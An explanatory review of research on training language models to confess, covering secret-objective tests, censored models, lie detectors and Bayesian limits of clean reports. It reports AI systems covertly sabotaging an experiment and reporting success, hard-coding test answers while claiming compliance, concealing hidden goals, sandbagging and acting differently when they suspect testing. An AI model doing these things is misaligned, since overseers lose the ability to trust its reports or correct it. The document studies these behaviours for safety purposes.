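Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out what mattered. In one variant, they trained the model only on the admissions, though the wrong answers still appeared earlier in the conversations. The model then revealed no details on any task, and on two tasks it became much less able to admit that it had an objective. Part of the effect returned when they added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the wrong answers something the model would say.

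Their explanation is that the model had nothing to learn from the admissions alone. Before any of this training, GPT-4.1 could already tell whether a quiz answer was true 99% of the time. Training it to give wrong answers, with no admissions afterwards, cut this to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. On this account, the full method pushes the model towards dishonesty and corrects it in the same conversation, and the correction carries over to secret objectives. This fits Marks's argument that self-report training only works if the model would otherwise have lied.

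Another experiment used questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult test, that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all 10 attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. One model learned to report the facts, so it rejected its usual wrong answer and endorsed the right one, which it presumably thought was false. Most of the effect on secret objectives disappeared. A second model learned to endorse the answer it believed and reject the one it did not, even though that was factually wrong, and most of the effect returned.

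This raises a concern about OpenAI's judge, which also marks down a sincere report when it catches an error that the model missed. The quiz results suggest that such corrections could make the reports more accurate but honesty less likely to spread. The method was also sensitive to mistakes. When the researchers reversed 10% of the admissions at random, the trained model became noticeably less forthcoming about its objectives.

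Training with an explicit instruction to be candid can also fail to make a model open when the instruction is absent. In one variant, every training conversation included a system message telling the model to acknowledge mistakes in its factual answers when the user asked about them. On two of the four tasks, the resulting model revealed no details. It may have learned to treat each admission as following that instruction, which the tests did not contain. A broader message describing an assistant that values honesty above all else increased disclosure on two tasks. A confession request is also an explicit instruction, so a model might learn to be open only when it receives one. This would matter less for confessions themselves, because developers would send the request whenever they wanted one, but it would matter a good deal to anyone hoping that confession training makes the assistant more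 open in ordinary use.

### Honesty or disobedience

GPT-4.1 had to disobey its system message to reveal its objective. Training could have caused this by making the model more honest or less obedient. Li and colleagues tested its obedience on 247 conflicts between a system message and a user's request, none involving deception. In one, the system message forbids personal opinions and the user asks for the model's strongest opinion about AI. Across these conflicts, GPT-4.1 followed the system message 72% of the time before training and 61% afterwards.

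Learning to give wrong answers caused the drop in obedience. The model trained only on admissions stayed obedient but revealed no details, so comparing the two models cannot show whether honesty or disobedience produced the confessions. The *Humanity's Last Exam* experiment is more helpful because its two models practised the same first answers and differed only in what they said about them afterwards. If practising the first answers weakens obedience, both models should have become about equally disobedient, yet one was far more forthcoming. A drop of 11 points also looks too small to turn a model that never confessed into one that nearly always did. Li and colleagues think weaker obedience probably contributed but doubt that it was the main cause. They recommend tests in which confessing does not break any instruction.

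The researchers also acknowledge that their instruction to keep quiet may be a weak incentive. The model loses nothing by confessing, and no aim of its own is at stake. Claude Sonnet 4's results support this doubt. Without training or a forced admission, it revealed up to 40% of the details on the same tasks, despite the same instruction to keep quiet.

The method makes a model more willing to describe its objective, but a model that learned an objective from examples of behaviour might pursue it without being able to describe it.

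### Training on genuine mistakes

The original recipe has a serious drawback, because a model that practises giving wrong answers keeps giving them. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that a model trained with this recipe gave wrong answers to 43% of a set of factual questions that GPT-4.1 answers correctly. Nobody would release such a model, so developers could use it only as an investigator that examines transcripts from the model they do release.

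Chaurasia and colleagues tried to remove the drawback by training on mistakes the model already makes. They asked GPT-4.1 each question in a large multiple-choice test 10 times and kept the questions it got right 40–80% of the time. They then trained one model to admit wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had never chosen, and another to admit GPT-4.1's own wrong answers to the same questions. They call the first version "off-policy" and the second "on-policy". Li and colleagues had used "on-policy" for wrong answers that a model learns to give during training, so the two papers give the original method opposite labels. "Planted errors" and "genuine errors" are simpler names for the two versions.

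Training on genuine errors avoided the loss of accuracy. The model trained on them got 11% of the factual questions wrong, close to the 9% for untrained GPT-4.1, while the model trained on planted errors got 48% wrong. But training on genuine errors also produced much less honesty. The researchers wrote right or wrong answers into each model's replies, told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on planted errors confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to right ones. For the model trained on genuine errors, the gap was 5 points, the same as with no training. On the two tutoring tasks with secret objectives, only the model trained on planted errors reliably described its objective when asked open questions.

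GPT-4.1 was much worse at admitting to hidden objectives after training on its own mistakes than after training on planted errors. Chaurasia and colleagues tested two possible explanations, and neither accounted for the gap. The first was that the model believes its own mistakes, so admitting them gives it no practice in revealing something it is hiding. But it made little difference whether the training used mistakes the model made only occasionally or mistakes it held strongly. The second was that the model trained on its own mistakes had learned to disown whatever it had said. It disowned its own wrong answers more often than the planted-error model (47% against 27%), but it rejected wrong answers from elsewhere just as often. The researchers describe the project as a negative result and note that it covers one model, mostly with a single training run for each version.

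This is an indirect warning for confession training. OpenAI's model also reported on its own answers, as in the version that failed to transfer. But many of those answers contained hacks and shortcuts that the model knew about, so they were more like planted errors than sincere mistakes. The quiz studies can't show whether confessing to known hacks carries over to secret objectives.

### Whether the test models are hiding anything

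A model that keeps quiet because its prompt instructs it to may not be concealing anything in the sense that worries safety researchers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* by classifying deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically, and distinguishing him from the dog takes experiments, such as watching what happens when the other party is clearly sceptical.

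Researchers at Google DeepMind observe that models trained to lie often admit it when asked, which they take as evidence that the deception is not very strategic. This makes asking "did you just lie to me" look extremely effective, but the researchers don't expect that with more powerful models. A confession request is an elaborate version of that question, so a high confession rate on a model trained to lie might mean that the request works, or that the model was never trying to hide the lie.

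Developers can train a model to deny its lies more stubbornly, but if it no longer tells the truth even without pressure to lie, researchers cannot show that it holds the belief it is supposed to be hiding. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect the model's behaviour in other ways. For instance, if a model secretly believes the user is a woman, that belief will affect its answers even if the model denies it.

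Role-play also complicates these tests. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether anyone has breached a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel and described the agent's posture. When told to stop role-playing and describe itself, the model almost always did so. In another test, a user with dangerous plans demanded a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave a wrong letter and then explained, without being asked, that it was deliberately obstructing the user. Someone who scored only the letter would miss this confession and count the answer as a lie.

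The same doubt applies to Li and colleagues' tasks. In one of them, the system message introduces the model as an assistant with a hidden agenda, so GPT-4.1 may have denied having an objective because the role called for it. This hardly matters to an investigator who wants to know what instructions a model received, because the denial is misleading either way. But it matters for predicting what a model would do with a goal of its own. Whether a model drops an assigned role when asked doesn't show much about whether it would admit to a real hidden goal.

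*Did you lie?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in June 2026, surveyed seven families of models. For three of them, the creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended, not what it believed. One of these teams had said that its models probably did not think of themselves as underperforming on purpose. For models that secretly follow coded instructions, like one of Wang and colleagues', the survey found it hard to rule out that the model had only learned which outputs go with which inputs, without keeping a secret.

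The strongest evidence of a belief came from a Claude model that secretly exploits biases in the models that score it. This model was outside the survey's main group, and the evidence is strong because it also exploited biases that its training had left out. Wang and colleagues found a version of it the hardest to make honest, so the model with the best evidence of a real hidden goal also responded worst to honesty training, though this is only one case.

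The Institute's researchers then built 13 models with better evidence of what they believe. Each reasons openly about its secret in its chain of thought and denies it in its answer. One set assumes that the user is a man or a woman. The version that assumes a woman uses feminine endings when it translates a first-person sentence into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then says it has no information. On questions that the training had not covered, these models acted on the assumption in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model. A version that underperforms on mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

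Lie detectors that had looked promising did badly on these models. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal states while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on the answers to unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
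| Classifier on internal states while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The third detector is the closest to a confession, because it reads the model's internal states when someone asks about a lie. It still worked well when the researchers gave an ordinary model the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt, but it failed once training had put the secret into the weights. Li and colleagues' results also come from secrets in a prompt, so they may not hold for secrets learned in training, although a plain question could succeed where this kind of detector fails.

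A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models. The researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning showed the belief, which gave this judge an advantage. They describe the problem as circular, because proving that a model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The test cannot include a lie that never shows in any setting. The researchers suggest using reinforcement learning to train models to confess when asked whether they lied, but did not try it.

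### Models trained to censor

Outside of any experiment, Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects, though the models sometimes give the true answer anyway. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two models in the Qwen3 family on 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts extracted from an uncensored model.

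In their study, the researchers asked each model, after it answered, whether it had made any inaccurate or biased statements, which is very close to asking for a confession. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, usually told its false answers from its true ones, though it also confessed to faults in many accurate answers. The smaller model's confessions were misleading, because it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

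When the researchers showed each model its own answer as if another model had written it, both models judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. So even the smaller model could recognise the falsehoods but failed when it had to report them as its own. Wang and colleagues saw the same advantage with Claude models. Developers could easily check a confession by giving the same model its answer in a fresh conversation and looking for faults that the confession left out.

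Training on general honesty also helped. The researchers adapted the kinds of examples that Wang and colleagues had used, none of them about the censored subjects. They pooled 10 answers to each question and counted a fact if the model got it right more often than it contradicted it. The share of facts that met this test rose from 26% to 73% for the smaller model. The model must have already stored these facts, because the training could not have taught them.

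Not all of this gain comes from greater honesty. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, perhaps because it weakened the censorship. Other methods bypassed the censorship. One presented the question as part of a document that contrasts a censored system with an unbiased one and let the model write the unbiased reply. Another filled the earlier part of the conversation with factual questions, and unrelated chat had much of the same effect. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed all the false answers.

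These models avoid one of the objections that Smith and colleagues raise, since nobody wrote a role for them to play. But they may not be deceiving strategically. A model could learn to recite an official account whenever certain words appear, and the results can be explained without assuming that it cares what the reader believes. A censored model also probably loses nothing by admitting an error, which makes it more striking that the smaller model's confessions were useless, since it had no evident aim to protect.

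### Concealment that nobody asked for

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published that summer on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, describes a search for serious misbehaviour by models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly acted on an aim and then faced direct questions. It was working as a research agent at an AI laboratory, where it had objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself, and its colleagues had overruled it.

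Nobody instructed Gemini to interfere or to hide anything. In its reasoning, it noted that cancelling the experiment openly would only lead the team to restart it. It secretly swapped in blank data, so the experiment ran normally but changed nothing. When writing a status update, it considered mentioning this, decided that it had been asked only for a summary of operations, and reported that the run had completed successfully.

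Before release, the project lead, a character played by an automated tester, then asked specifically whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini admitted what it had done. It later said that the questions had "left me no room to lie by omission".

Nobody sent Gemini a formal confession request, but the lead's questions served a similar purpose. Gemini had a motive to hide the sabotage, and admitting it worked against that motive because the team could then repeat the experiment with the right data. Even so, Gemini admitted the sabotage rather than lie when a direct question forced the choice. An open request for a summary had let it avoid that choice. OpenAI's confession request falls between an open request and a direct question, since "use the approved data" would be hard to leave off its list of instructions. The lead's questions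 also drew on a suspicion about local changes, which a standard request would not include.

This is a single transcript, which the researchers chose because it was the clearest. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in 8 others it interfered but told the team. These counts do not show how often Gemini admitted the sabotage when asked directly. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one of 20 runs. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

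Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. It made no such remark in the transcript with the admission, but it may still have suspected a test. A model that suspects a test might confess more readily than one that believes the consequences are real.

The cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 come from its own testing and training rather than an invented workplace. Engadget reported six incidents, including the fabricated earnings figures and GPT-5.6 Sol's notes on hiding mistakes. Some of the models also used an internal software repository as a message board. Engadget does not mention anyone asking the models to confess, so these cases show that models will help conceal failures without being told to, but not whether they would keep doing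 so when questioned.

A later copy of the model that reads such a note has an instruction to keep quiet in its context, much as GPT-4.1 did in Li and colleagues' tasks. There, the untrained model obeyed and the trained one mostly did not. But GPT-4.1 received its instruction in a system message, whereas a note from an earlier copy has no authority over a developer's request for a confession. Researchers could test the effect of such a note fairly directly by placing one in a model's working files, giving the model a task it is likely to fail, and comparing its confessions with and without the note.

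## What the results say about deliberately hidden goals

A developer who collects thousands of confessions from a model will see it admit that it hard-coded tests, miscounted sentences and never read some documents. The developer could naturally conclude that the model is open about its failures and would also admit to a hidden goal if it had one.

That conclusion depends on several further assumptions. The model must have had a reason to hide at least some of the failures it admitted. It must regard a goal as something to confess and be able to describe it. It must also answer the same way when it believes the consequences are real. OpenAI's results give little support for any of these assumptions.

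### A test with nothing to detect

The OpenAI team found no intentional omissions before or after confession training. This is good news about the model, but it also means the experiments could not show what confession training does to a model that deliberately withholds information.

Similarly, doctors who try a new test only on healthy people learn how often it raises a false alarm, but not how many sick people it would miss.

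There may have been no deliberately hidden goals to find. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports that the private reasoning of models like DeepSeek-R1 contains no traces of scheming in ordinary training environments, although these models know a great deal about AI training, can reason for many steps and sometimes hack their rewards. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning was under no training pressure to look harmless. If ordinary environments don't produce scheming, training confessions across all of them, as Barak and colleagues plan, would not test the method on a scheming model. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes on hiding mistakes suggest that the essay's observation may not hold for every later model.

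Finding no intentional omissions limits how common they are likely to be. Suppose a fraction p of the model's misses are intentional omissions, and researchers examine n misses. The chance of finding no intentional omissions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with no cases in 100 misses we can be fairly confident that the true share is below 3%, and with none in 1,000, below 0.3%. The bound covers only misses like the ones examined, from the same model on the same kinds of test, so it can't be extended to a model that has a goal to protect.

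A study of other models shows how poorly such a bound can generalize. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks. Each had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. For example, a function that detects palindromes was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said they would accept the task once every test passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code that satisfied the contradictory one.

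Two Claude models never cheated. Five other models cheated in 467 episodes. Two judge models compared each agent's reasoning with its final report to the user. The table shows how often an agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning but either left it out of its report or implied that its code followed the specification.

| Model | Episodes with cheating | Knew of the conflict and did not disclose it |
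|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 13 (17%) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 16 (19%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 32 (31%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 98 (82%) |

Kimi K3 had no cases in 83, which puts its rate below about 3.6%. That estimate applies only to Kimi K3, since Gemini's rate on the same tasks was 82%. In one task, Gemini added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the faulty test, used a correct method for all other inputs, and reported that all tests had passed.

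These were ordinary end-of-task reports, and nobody asked the agents to confess. Many of the omissions may also have served no purpose. When the researchers told the agents that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes. An agent with a strong reason to deceive the user would probably not have stopped so easily. The study is therefore weak evidence of strategic concealment, but it does show that we can infer little about one model from a count of zero in another.

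### A goal that breaks no instruction

Even an honest model might leave a goal out of its confession, because the request asks about its last answer and the instructions that answer should have satisfied. Suppose a programming assistant wants its users to depend on it, so it writes code that works but is slightly harder to follow than it needs to be. Since each answer does what the user asked, the model could truthfully report that it followed every instruction and never mention the goal. A very conscientious model might add an implicit instruction to keep the code readable, but its confession would still describe a fault in one answer without revealing the goal that affects many of them.

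OpenAI's sandbagging test showed something similar on a small scale, when the model admitted its wrong answers without mentioning the deployment threshold.

The model also has to know its own tendencies well enough to describe them. *Strangers to Themselves* compared what models said they would do in a described situation with what they did. Direct self-reports had a correlation of only 0.04 with behaviour, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The models also understated harmful behaviour, by 0.19 on average and by 0.42 on one benchmark. The correlation rose only to 0.22 when models instead chose which of two situations was more likely to provoke the behaviour.

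Ozer and Nti found a similar gap with a different method. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about cutting corners at work, but it cheated on 86% of the programming tasks. Both studies asked about behaviour in general, while a confession concerns something the model has just done, which is easier to report. A vague tendency is presumably also harder to describe than a goal the model explicitly plans around. But a question about a hidden goal is closer to these general questions than to a question about a miscounted sentence.

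### How much a clean report is worth

A calculation with illustrative figures shows what a developer can learn from a confession that mentions no problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a goal, and that an honest model mentions no problem 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the honest model admits an ordinary fault or raises a false alarm.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 100 hide a goal and 900 are honest. The honest models give 810 clean reports. If the hiding models give clean reports 95% of the time, they add 95, so about 10.5% of the 905 clean reports come from hiding models. The developer learns almost nothing from a clean report. The chance that the model is hiding a goal rises slightly from 10%, because hiding models give clean reports a little more often than honest ones. If hiding models give clean reports only 20% of the time, they add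 20, and the chance falls to 20 in 830, or about 2.4%.

A clean report is therefore reassuring only if a model with a hidden goal would often admit it. Nobody has measured how often a model would fail to admit a goal it acquired by itself. For secrets that researchers gave to models, the rates vary widely. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 never admitted its secret objective under direct questioning before training, and failed to admit it only about 4% of the time afterwards. Wang and colleagues' model was honest about its trained-in goal 36% of the time after honesty training, so it concealed the goal in roughly 64% of its answers. In the calculation above, these rates of not admitting the goal (100%, 4% and 64%) would put the chance of a hidden goal after a clean report at 11%, 0.5% and 7.3% respectively.

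Collecting more clean reports soon stops helping. Suppose the developer doesn't know how well a model would conceal a hidden goal, and thinks it equally likely that such a model would give a clean report 95% or 20% of the time. One clean report lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 6.6%, and a second lowers it to 6.1%. The chance then rises with each further clean report, reaching 8.7% after ten. The first few reports rule out most of the poor hiders, but further reports cannot rule out the good ones. This calculation treats the reports as independent, which overstates the value of collecting more, since a model that has decided to conceal something will probably do so consistently.

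Suppose a hiding model admits its goal whenever its report is not clean. The 100 hiding models then make 5 admissions if they stay clean 95% of the time and 80 if they stay clean 20% of the time. How strongly an admission suggests a hidden goal depends on how many of the 900 honest models falsely admit to one.

| Honest models that falsely admit a hidden goal | Chance of a hidden goal after an admission, if hiding models admit 5% of the time | Same, if they admit 80% of the time |
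|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 36% | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 47% |

If false admissions are rare, an admission is strong evidence of a hidden goal, even from models that almost never make one. In the bottom row, a developer treats every confessed fault as a sign of a hidden goal. But if models with hidden goals rarely admit anything, a model that confesses to any fault is less likely than average to have a hidden goal.

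False admissions are not always rare. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to traits that nobody had trained into it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied 14 models with implanted quirks and found that how often they confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the prompt. When asked, a control model that had learned from a teacher with no such quirk gave a specific confession that sounded misaligned but matched nothing anyone had implanted. It mostly described goals of maximising engagement and data, and the details depended largely on how the question was worded.

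A detailed confession can therefore still be invented. To check, a developer could ask about the goal in several ways, each suggesting different details. An invented goal should change with the question, but a real one should stay roughly the same and predict behaviour that the developer can look for.

### Saying what a reviewer would have said

The calculation doesn't show how a model that hides its goals would behave after confession training. According to a well-known argument, training could teach it to sound honest without being honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery while people watch through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses the sequence whose pictures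 people would rate best.

Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the picture still looks fine. The system must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the picture. So its designers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the system's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

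The designers can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and two kinds of reporter would score perfectly on those cases. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer, much like the imitator that worried some readers of the January post. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when the designers need the truth.

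A confession is also a second output that draws on the computations behind the first, with a judge in place of the human labeller. When a model hard-codes the answer to a test, both kinds of reporter would confess, because anyone who reads the code can see the cheat. A high confession rate on visible hacks therefore doesn't show which kind the model has become. If a goal leaves no trace in the answer, a human simulator, which reports what the judge would believe, would report full compliance.

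The sandbagging result would fit a human simulator, because an outsider with the answer key could see that the answers were wrong but could only suspect the motive. The confession format could equally well have produced the result.

There are good replies to the argument. Christiano and colleagues use a very demanding standard, rejecting a training method if they can find a single plausible case where it fails. They show that an honest reporter isn't guaranteed, but they don't estimate how likely a dishonest one is. A commenter on the January post pointed out that a method can fail this test and still be useful for controlling systems of roughly human ability.

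Another participant noted that the simulator will sometimes guess wrong if developers vary how they evaluate each case, whereas an honest reporter doesn't need to guess. But models are very good at this kind of guessing. Most of their training consists of predicting what a person would say next, and they get very little practice describing their own internal states. As models improve, they should guess wrong less often, so the advantage of honesty should shrink.

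Some evidence suggests that trained reporters can do better than simulate a reader. The reviewer that Dietz and colleagues trained often named biases that no outsider could have inferred. But its training examples came from a model with extra information, whereas OpenAI's confession judge usually has less information than the model it scores, which favours a simulator.

### Confidence that training is over

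Models are rewarded for honest confessions only during training, and a commenter on the January post thought that models might quite often be more than 99.9999% confident that they were not in training. For example, a superintelligent system might find an opportunity for tampering that no human would have thought of, so nobody could have planted it as a test. The failure might also be rare and serious, such as a model trying to copy itself out of its developer's control. If this never happened during training, developers would have to train the model on transcripts written for it, which it might recognise as artificial.

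Suppose a model is 99.9999% confident that it is not in training. If it chose its confessions by weighing their consequences, it would lie whenever the gain from a successful lie in the real world was more than about a millionth of the loss from a failed lie in training, and no realistic penalty would change that.

Models' behaviour depends on whether they think someone is watching. In its 2025 work on scheming, OpenAI found that covert actions became more common when it removed remarks about being tested from models' private reasoning, and less common when it added them. Training against scheming cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in specially built tests, but cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2% in conversations representative of real use. OpenAI measured the two in different ways and doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller, but suggests that models' awareness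 of being tested may be one factor. Ozer and Nti found that Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 episodes normally, but in 26 of 60 when notified that a human auditor would review every file change. These results are about models' actions, and their confessions may depend less on whether they think someone is watching.

One of the OpenAI authors hopes to make confessions less sensitive to whether a model believes it is in training. The author agreed that models may get better at recognising when they are not in training, and that a model with long-term goals might try to shape its confessions. But the author thought developers could train models to confess truthfully until it became a reflex. As an example, the author said that if developers trained a model to write an exclamation mark after every "apple", even a superintelligence could not stop itself from doing so. If honest confession worked like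 this, the model's beliefs about training would not matter, because it would not be choosing whether to confess.

The author also identified a weakness in this idea: a model that knew about its reflex might try to "jailbreak itself" by adding text to its context that would make its later confession inaccurate. Nobody knows how to prevent this yet, though the author would count it as significant progress if models had to do this to cheat. Developers might also be able to spot the added text. The notes that GPT-5.6 Sol left for its future iterations are an early, crude example of text that could have this effect. Dietz and colleagues' separate reviewer would also be vulnerable, because it reads everything the main model has written.

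The comparison with "apple" also makes confessing a hidden goal look easier than it is. In that example, the trigger is a visible word and the response is always the same. To confess a hidden goal, the model would have to recognise that the goal is relevant and then describe it. Training can build the reflex only from admissions that the judge can reward, and so far these have mostly concerned broken instructions. A model could report every broken instruction and still never mention a goal that didn't break any.

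Another commenter expected that a model aware enough to keep incriminating hints out of its private reasoning would be just as careful in its confessions. The author replied that it was not clear a model could avoid being honest in either. Researchers could partly settle this by persuading a confession-trained model in some conversations that it was in real use and in others that it was in a test, then comparing its confessions.

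### Cheats that the developers planted

A reader of the January post suggested planting cheats, which addresses the problem of the human simulator more directly. When a planted cheat is too subtle for an ordinary reader to notice, the simulator reports no problem, while the honest reporter describes the cheat and earns the reward. The reward would then favor the honest reporter, which it doesn't when both give the same answer.

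The quiz studies offer some support, since training on planted errors carried over to secret objectives much better than training on the model's own mistakes.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) applies the idea to whole behaviours. The researchers trained many versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. Some were sandbaggers that answered mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then trained a single adapter to make each version describe its own behaviour, and tested it on versions held out of its training. Since the same adapter has to produce different descriptions for different versions, it cannot succeed by learning one stock confession and has to use something about the model it is attached to.

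The main weakness, raised in the same discussion, is that a competent schemer may recognise the planted cheats, confess to those and hide its own. Planted cheats are also a kind of honeypot, and Barak and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on honeypots.

Developers could make planted cheats harder for models to recognise by using real ones. When a confession reveals a loophole in an ordinary task, they could keep some copies of that task for confession training instead of fixing them all. But some model would already have admitted these cheats, so they would provide little practice in disclosing the kind that models don't admit.

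A second weakness is that a model may have no wish to hide an implanted behaviour. A model trained on examples of sandbagging, for instance, may not care whether anyone finds out. Teaching it to describe the behaviour solves the problem of self-knowledge, which is valuable, but a model with a goal of its own might know what that goal is and still not tell the developers.

### Using confessions without knowing which kind of model one has

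If models are not scheming, confessions are useful. OpenAI presents them mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, both during training and after release, and as one layer among several. They can also expose faulty tasks and graders. Kimi K3's reports in the programming study are a possible example, although nobody had asked it to confess. In 70 of its 83 episodes of cheating, it clearly explained that a test contradicted the specification and asked the team to correct the test. A developer who read this could fix the test or clarify the instructions. The extra instruction that Ozer and Nti tried suggests that clarifying the instructions can remove the cheating.

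Confessions can also flag bad answers. When a model admits that it skipped part of a task, a developer could automatically have it try again, or pass the answer to a person if the stakes are high. False alarms waste some time but do little other harm. Even a confession that reports no failures has some value, at least for the kinds that the model is good at noticing.

If models are scheming, their confessions can mislead developers. A developer might release a model partly because its confessions were clean, when a model hiding a goal would have produced the same reports. If a newer version confesses less often, that could look like progress when the model has simply become better at concealment. A scheming model might also report loopholes it has no use for while keeping quiet about the ones it needs, and its candour about small faults could earn it trust that it then exploits.

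Developers don't need to know whether a model is honest or hiding something if they let only its admissions change what they do. When it admits something, they can repair a task, recheck an answer or open an investigation. When it doesn't, they can run every other safety test as before, so a model that is hiding something can't avoid those tests by giving a clean report. The drawback is that developers spend time on some tests that a clean report from an honest model might have let them skip.
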